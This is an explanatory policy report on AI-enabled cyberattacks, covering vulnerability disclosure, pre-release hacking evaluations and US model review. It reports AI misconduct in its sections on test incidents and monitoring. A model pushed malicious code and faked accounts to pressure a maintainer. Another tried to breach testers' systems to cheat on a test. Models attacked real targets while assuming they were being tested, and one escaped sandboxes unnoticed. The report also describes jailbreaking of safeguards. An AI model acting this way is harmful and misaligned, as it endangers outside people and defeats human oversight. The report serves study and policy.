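# Policy responses to AI-enabled cyberattacks: testing models before release, or disclosing and patching software flaws

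## How has AI changed the race between finding software flaws and fixing them?

An AI-enabled cyberattack is a break-in, theft or act of sabotage in which the attacker uses an AI model to find a software flaw, write code that exploits it, or run the operation. Governments can act on the model by testing it before release, limiting who may use it, or stopping the release. They can also act on the software by setting rules for how people report flaws, how soon makers repair them, and how soon everyone else installs the repairs. Both approaches aim to get the repair in place before the attack.

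### From discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library, a body of publicly readable code that other programs borrow to secure their connections. Billions of devices use it. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic ran a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, over more than a thousand open-source projects, and in wolfSSL the model turned up a *vulnerability*: a mistake that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. It also built an *exploit*, meaning working code that uses the vulnerability. An attacker with that code could forge the certificates that vouch for a website's identity, and host a fake bank page that looks perfectly genuine to a visitor. A flaw of this kind is a *zero-day* for as long as no repair exists.

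Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes the usual steps after someone finds a flaw. Someone at the company or at an outside security firm reproduces the problem, judges its severity, checks whether a fix already exists, and privately sends a report to the *maintainers*, the people (often unpaid volunteers) who look after the program. The finder publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline, a practice called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. By convention, the deadline is 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes first.

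A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch the serious bugs that Mythos Preview found. Publication usually comes with an advisory and a number in the public list of known flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194.

A published patch protects a machine only once someone installs it. Organisations often test patches first, because a change to one program can break another, and some delay for less justifiable reasons. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports the rating company's finding that vulnerabilities attackers were known to be exploiting took a median of 87 days to patch. That is about six times the two weeks that maintainers spent writing fixes. The figures cover different sets of flaws, so this is only a rough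 comparison, but installation seems to take longer than writing the fix.

Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported in November that Google had discovered an AI framework that analyses security patches and generates exploits from them. Sometimes AI can find a flaw before the patch is public. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents did this "just by knowing roughly what it was about". If that is typical, anyone involved in the private stage of disclosure could expose a flaw by giving a rough idea of what it concerns.

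### The exposure window

The *exposure window* is the time during which attackers can use a flaw and most of their potential victims have not yet closed it. Let A be the date on which attackers are able to exploit the flaw, and D the date by which most systems have the patch. Then

exposure window = D − A, or zero if D comes before A.

In a hypothetical case, attackers have a working exploit on day 10, the maintainers publish a patch on day 14, and most systems have it 87 days later, on day 101. Attackers therefore have a 91-day window. A control on AI models that delayed the exploit until day 40 would cut the window to 61 days. Getting organisations to install the patch in 44 days instead of 87 would cut it to 48 days, and both measures together would cut it to 18.

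Pre-release testing, restricted access and blocked releases all try to delay A, while disclosure rules and patching deadlines try to bring D forward. But changing one date can also change the other. Defenders use the same models to find flaws, so a government that kept a model from everybody would delay D along with A and might gain nothing. Under *staged access*, a developer tries to avoid this by giving a model to selected defenders first and to everyone else later. Similarly, if attackers learn of a flaw from its patch, publishing the patch sooner also brings A forward, and the gain depends on how quickly people install it.

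The window measures the opportunity for attack, which is much more common than actual harm. *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (Help Net Security, 2024) reports on an analysis by Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins. Among vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 that had published exploit code or a demonstration, Mandiant knew of no real attacks on 72%. The difficulty of exploiting a flaw and the attacker's potential gain predicted the speed of attack better than publicity did. The formula also ends the window when most systems have the patch, but attackers go on exploiting flaws in unpatched systems for months or years afterwards.

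### Attackers were getting faster before 2026

Mandiant has for years published an average *time-to-exploit*, the number of days between a patch's release and the first attack, for flaws that attackers are known to have used. The early figures below come from Duo's *Attackers Are Getting Faster at Exploiting Flaws*, the 2023 figure from the 2024 Help Net Security article, and the last two from that outlet's later report, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

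| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
| --- | --- |
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

Mandiant's estimate of −7 days, reported by Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*, means that exploitation came, on average, a week before the patch. The average can be negative because a zero-day attack, which comes before the patch, counts as a negative number of days. For example, if attackers exploit seven flaws 20 days before the patch and three others 10, 20 and 40 days after it, the total is −140 + 70 = −70 days, or an average of −7 across the ten flaws. A negative average therefore doesn't mean that attackers always beat the patch. In this example they were late three times out of ten, about the same proportion that Mandiant found in 2023, when 97 of the 138 exploited flaws it studied were zero-days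 and 41 were not.

The fall therefore reflects both faster attackers and a larger share of zero-days. Duo noted that the share barely moved between 2020–21 and 2021–22, so the drop from 44 days to 32 reflects attackers getting quicker. By 2023 the share had risen, which explains part of the drop to 5 days. The number of exploited zero-days has not surged since, though. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

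None of this is good evidence about AI. The −7 days figure is based on incidents from 2025, before Mythos Preview, and Kutscher wrote that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. Exploits were the most common way in, but they accounted for only 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, and neither faster patching nor a ban on bug-finding models would do much to stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Later evidence does point to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a study of disclosure and exploitation statistics from September, found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

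Patching can still help despite the negative average, as the case of Microsoft's SharePoint Server, which Mandiant's investigators encountered repeatedly in 2025, suggests. At least two groups exploited a flaw in it (CVE-2025-53770) before any patch existed, so installing updates could not have stopped them. Help Net Security reported that three more groups joined in after Microsoft released patches in late July, and installing the patches promptly would have helped against those three.

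### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and to organisations that maintain critical software, so they could search their own code first.

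Claude Mythos Preview stood out for its ability to build exploits. In the technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. They tested both models on vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, the researchers graded each crash from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got no further than level 3, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later called this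 ability one of the main reasons for holding back a general release.

The best-known flaw from that spring had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It was in the code that tracks which pieces of a transmission have arrived. When the other computer reported that it had received a certain range of data, OpenBSD checked the end of the range but not the start. Anyone who could connect to the machine could send a start so far from any real value that the arithmetic overflowed, and the program then treated a single number as both below one limit and above another. It deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the one it had just deleted, and crashed.

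The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs of the model, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues report that even Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had a complete, working exploit by morning after asking the model the evening before for a way to take over a machine remotely.

The model's hacking ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning, without Anthropic training it specifically to hack. The same gains make a model better at writing patches, so it is hard to restrict one ability and keep the other. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, older tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. They concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

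Fixes have so far lagged behind discoveries. When the April post appeared, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the team had found. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers, of which 75 had been patched. This count was early, since most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet passed, and it probably missed some fixes. But several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked the company to slow down.

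### Warnings and doubts

On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning. They expected frontier models to exceed what industry was preparing for, and wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They advised connecting fewer systems to the outside, patching faster, replacing software that its maker no longer supports, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing for breaches. The agencies acknowledged that these steps were not new, and all of them are for the organisations that run software to take. The statement contains no call to restrict the models.

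Many specialists thought the alarm excessive. Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026) quotes Schneier calling the April announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic", though he granted that AI systems were already extraordinarily good at finding and exploiting flaws. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American, in *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, that many colleagues saw roughly what they had expected, and that security vendors have a rational incentive to emphasise severe outcomes. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the model's result in a British government test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, because the defences in the test were weak.

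In Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), a researcher with early access to Mythos said that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle for months if not years, and that the hard part was checking, ranking and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, said that most threats still did not use AI and that ransomware gangs could already complete an attack in under an hour.

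Some of these doubts are stronger than others. The claim that Mythos Preview was more of the same is hard to reconcile with the Firefox result, although Anthropic ran that test on its own product. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a better argument from the sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of hacking benchmarks but its launch did not attract comparable attention. That makes Mythos Preview less special, but it also means that a second company had reached a similar level within weeks, which is not reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both models then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

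The practitioners' point about repair has held up well, with 75 patches for 530 reports. Their suggestion that attackers would be slow to benefit looks weaker now than it did in May, given Google's September findings and the discovery of the patch-analysing tool. Schneier himself wrote in September about how AI shortens the time to an exploit.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and since October it has offered qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind.

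## What can a test before release show about a model's hacking ability?

Evaluators measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a task and checking whether it succeeds. Developers test their own models, and outside firms and government bodies test them too. The government bodies include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under agreements with their developers. The tasks vary a lot in how closely they resemble a real break-in.

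### From exam questions to working exploits

The easiest test to run is a set of questions about hacking. The UK's AISI started with chat-based tests like this in 2023, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The answers show what a model knows, but not whether it can use that knowledge on a computer that responds in unexpected ways.

A *capture-the-flag* puzzle tests hacking ability directly. The model must break into a small target system that has a weakness and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest 8 require ten or more years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later,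 Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

AISI also estimates how long each short task would take a human expert, which lets it express a model's ability as a length of time. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI used this measure in February to estimate a doubling time of 4.7 months. The measure is fairly rough. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or longer.

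Capture-the-flag targets are usually artificial, so other tests use real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model gets a known vulnerability and tries to climb a ladder:

1. make the browser run the faulty code, and reproduce the crash;
2. read and write parts of memory that should be out of reach;
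3. take control of which instructions the program carries out next;
4. run any code the attacker likes.

Only the top rung lets an attacker take over the target, and an average score may not show whether a model reaches it. In July 2026 CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32% overall but never reached the top rung. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

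A model may have read about a known flaw during training, and a real attacker often has to find the flaw first. FrontierCyber, a test from the security firm Irregular, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 15%.

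### The Last Ones, a simulated attack in 32 steps

Unlike these tests, a *cyber range* requires a model to keep a long attack going across many machines. It is a simulated network of computers, services and vulnerabilities. The best-documented one is AISI's The Last Ones, which imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines on four subnetworks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

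The model starts with access to the network and a standard kit of hacking tools. Its goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it has to map the network, exploit a weakness on one machine, steal login details, use them to move to other machines, and take apart a program to work out what it does. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators group the 32 steps into nine milestones and give partial credit for each milestone the model reaches.

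Each run can use up to 100 million *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A full run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 at list prices. The table shows the results roughly by date.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 |
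| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not given | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Ten runs is a small sample. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, using the standard 95% confidence interval. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 with AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5, which was 2 of 10, but a gap of one run doesn't show which model was better.

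A low success rate can still matter if attempts are cheap. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3 and ten runs, the chance is 97%. On The Last Ones, a failed run costs only the money spent on tokens. On a real network, a clumsy attempt may set off an alarm and get the attacker locked out, so the formula probably overstates the attacker's chance of success.

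The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would normally trigger an alert. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate systems for office staff, administrators and researchers, encrypts or signs internal traffic, and runs software that monitors each machine for attacks. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberate route for the model to find.

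The model starts on a machine connected to the network, with no login details. It has to recover the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research division's main administrator account. AISI gave the models only that goal.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, tested them with experiments,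 and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen any of these behaviours in its earlier ranges.

This is much stronger evidence than the results on The Last Ones, though the network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists three caveats. A mistake in the router's settings let a model impersonate a machine inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation. Finally, the range had automated defences, but no human or AI was watching it, whereas a real company's security team would have had 15 hours to notice something.

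Zero Energy also differs from most companies. It is small and has no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Real users click on malicious links and old systems go unpatched, so their absence probably made the range harder to attack. The lack of cloud security tools may have made it easier.

### Ability, safeguards and added help

AISI ran both ranges to find out what a model can do with its *safeguards* switched off. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that are supposed to stop a released model from helping attackers. Turning them off helps find the worst case, for instance if someone steals the model or gets round its protections, and allows comparison with the developer's own danger levels. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severities in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out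 new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI said its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that threshold.

But most attackers will use the public version, which has safeguards. Testers have to check those safeguards separately, by trying to get past them. A prompt that gets past them is a *jailbreak*, and a universal jailbreak works on every type of forbidden request. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

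OpenAI reports that its newer model, Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but once an attacker finds a jailbreak that works, they can reuse it and share it with others until the developer notices.

Safeguard tests are much less informative for open-weight models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the joint British and American test. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but AISI got round the refusals by asking again. Even if an open-weight model refused everything at release, anyone with the files could often undo the training that makes it refuse.

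The hardest thing to measure is *uplift*, which is how much a model helps a particular attacker beyond the tools that person already has. An evaluator could give the same target to two similar groups of people, one with the new model and one with only existing tools, and compare how many in each group break in and how long they take. The result would depend on who took part, since a novice might gain a chance of breaking in that they didn't have before, while an experienced team might mostly save time. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

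Anthropic engineers with no security training used a model to produce a working exploit overnight. This suggests that the model can help untrained people write exploits, but nobody had the engineers' colleagues try an older model for comparison, and people who work at an AI company are unusually good at using AI.

The comparison also changes as freely downloadable models improve. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap in 2025 had been six to ten months. A full run on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. If a new closed model is only slightly better than what anyone can download, releasing it adds little to what an attacker can do. By July, Kimi K3 could sometimes complete The Last Ones, so that ability was a poor reason to hold back a closed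 model. There is no comparable result yet for Zero Energy, because AISI has published results there only for OpenAI's models.

### Budgets, tools and full marks

A test score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. One of the biggest influences is how much computing the evaluator allows. AISI caps its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that cap, and the sixth on every attempt when the cap was removed. On the ranges, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, and newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. A criminal group or an intelligence service could presumably spend more than $85 on a target it cared about.

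A model's hacking ability also depends on the software around it, which lets the model run commands, keeps track of what it has tried and decides what to show it next. When the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished at first. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that several others could do the same with a cheap piece of such software. An official who had used the first ranking to decide which models needed restrictions would have left those models unrestricted.

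Evaluators also run out of difficult tests. Mythos Preview completed the six longest of AISI's short tasks every time, even with the cap, so the institute can no longer tell where the model's ability stops. In July, the best models reached the top level of ExploitBench about half the time. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper. The benchmark can't show differences in ability between models that get full marks.

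Harder tests may not stay hard for long either. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve attempts in a test that ran from 10 to 13 November. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test might behave differently during it. AISI found in December that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This is only indirect evidence that models act differently when they suspect a test, because monitoring also happens outside tests.

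Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newer models, to try to measure how suspecting a test affects the model's choices. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of behaviour tests, the evidence suggested that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did. For three earlier Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. This seems a fair complaint, because a model that becomes a little more cautious in tests is a much smaller problem than one that hides what it would do elsewhere.

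A model that suspects it is being tested could hold back on purpose and score too low on hacking ability. It can't fake breaking into a network, though, so GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes are evidence of its ability whatever it suspected at the time. A failure or a refusal to attack is harder to interpret.

A model can also wrongly decide that a real situation is a test, and in 2026 this turned out to be dangerous.

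### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and October 2026, developers disclosed that models had got into real computer systems belonging to outsiders during tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that the models came from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

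AISI had an incident of its own in July, during a hacking evaluation in which it gave models internet access because real attackers have it. According to AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project outside the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says this caused no real-world harm. On another occasion, AISI accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve. AISI reports that the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

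In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators not to excuse bad behaviour in a simulation just because the model said it was in one.

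These incidents are a downside of testing, and some of the people they affect never agreed to take part. AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and made three changes before resuming most of its work around 1 October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened control over internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their surroundings.

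The changes should make a repeat less likely, but a model tested without free access to the internet lacks something a real attacker would have, so the test may underestimate it. New models can also arrive while tests are paused. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical", on 3 September, while the institute's most dangerous tests were on hold.

Live monitoring may also become less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 escaped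 the weakest sandbox without an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Still, a weak sandbox with this kind of monitor gives a testing body little assurance.

### What an official can conclude

For an official deciding whether a model can be released, a success in a test report is solid evidence that the model can carry out that task against that target at that price. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and a bigger budget, better tools or a human helper could raise it further.

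The official also has to ask which version the evaluators tested. An early version of Mythos Preview completed 3 attacks in 10 attempts, and a later version with the same name completed 6 in 10. GPT-5.5's safeguards changed after AISI broke them. A report on an earlier version is still useful, but a sensible official would want somebody to repeat at least the safeguard tests on the version the public will get.

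If the rules set a fixed pass mark, as the NSA's classified benchmark does in the United States, someone will have to keep adjusting it or replacing the test. A score that only one or two models reached in April may be typical of free, downloadable models a year later. The rule would then cover many models whose release makes little difference, and the official could not use it to identify the few whose release matters.

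A high score also isn't enough to decide whether to block the release, because defenders want the same ability, and the tests don't measure how many attackers would use it or how many flaws defenders would fix with it. Martin noted in late September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Attackers may have been slow to adopt the models, the safeguards may have worked, or the attacks may have gone undetected, and officials couldn't determine which by testing a model on a cyber range.

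AISI published its Zero Energy results about two weeks after OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra. The NCSC's public response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urged organisations that might be attacked to reassess their risks. The range's software dated from before September 2026, so AISI's result doesn't show whether a network with the latest patches would have kept the models out.

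## How does the United States review models before release?

No American law requires developers to let the government test a model before release, and Congress has never required a licence to release one. The government relies on voluntary arrangements. Developers have had testing agreements with CAISI since 2024. In June 2026 an executive order added a second review, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. By early December members of Congress had put forward three bills that would make parts of these arrangements compulsory.

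### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration later renamed the institute, and observers expected it to focus on speeding up AI. But it kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes.

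On 5 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after public release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and staff from other agencies can take part.

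By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Counting from August 2024, that is about two a month. The total doesn't show how many of the tests concerned hacking, or how many came early enough for the developer to act on them. NIST says the agreements have encouraged voluntary product improvements, but gives no example of a company that fixed, delayed or withheld a model because of a CAISI result.

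CAISI's position is also insecure. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, created it in its present form. A later secretary could therefore presumably close it or give it other work. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days as director, reportedly under pressure. Chris Fall replaced him.

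### Section 3 of the June order

By early May the White House was planning a larger role for itself, and its officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials favoured giving the government first access to new models without blocking their release. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also supported early access, saying it would be "insane" for the spy agencies to lack it, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He wanted the Commerce Department to have a role as well.

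President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to prepare the following process:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model is a *covered frontier model*.
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold.
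3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", under terms that protect the company's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The NSA director must consult several officials about the threshold, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Agencies must consult the Commerce Department about the overall process, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult it about the threshold. CAISI had already done 40 evaluations, but section 3 doesn't mention it, so it has no guaranteed part in deciding which models are dangerous.

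Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no date for general release. If the partners then had the model to themselves for 45 days, the public would get it up to 75 days after the government did. Defenders outside government benefit from the first 30 days only if officials use the time to find flaws and report them to the software's makers. The NSA has reasons to keep some flaws secret, because it also breaks into foreign networks.

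Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, but not to build something like the Zero Energy range. An agency that found its benchmark too easy for a new model couldn't make a harder one before its access ended.

The order sets no pass mark and no penalty, so a developer can skip the process or release a model even after an alarming result. Under a final clause, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it applies only to section 3. Another part of the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so an agency could still use some other law against a model.

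A commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have used this order to create a mandatory licence anyway. The administration would have needed authority from an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Without either, the courts would quickly have blocked the attempt.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences between that draft and the signed order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. The draft also provided for consulting the standards institute's director directly, while the signed order routes consultation with the institute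 through the commerce secretary.

The length of the review matters to a company because its competitors keep improving while it waits. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, as the British institute estimated in February, it grows by about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90. A model could therefore lose much of its lead over its rivals during a 90-day review, but would lose fairly little during a 30-day one.

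Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry. He thought that Sacks had delayed the order but that the version eventually signed was practically the same, and that companies still had reason to fear a voluntary system would become mandatory. A commentary in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* similarly describes the change as a very small concession and the order as the groundwork for licensing.

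### The unpublished framework

The order left the details to a framework that agencies had to finish by 1 August. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished, but it had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

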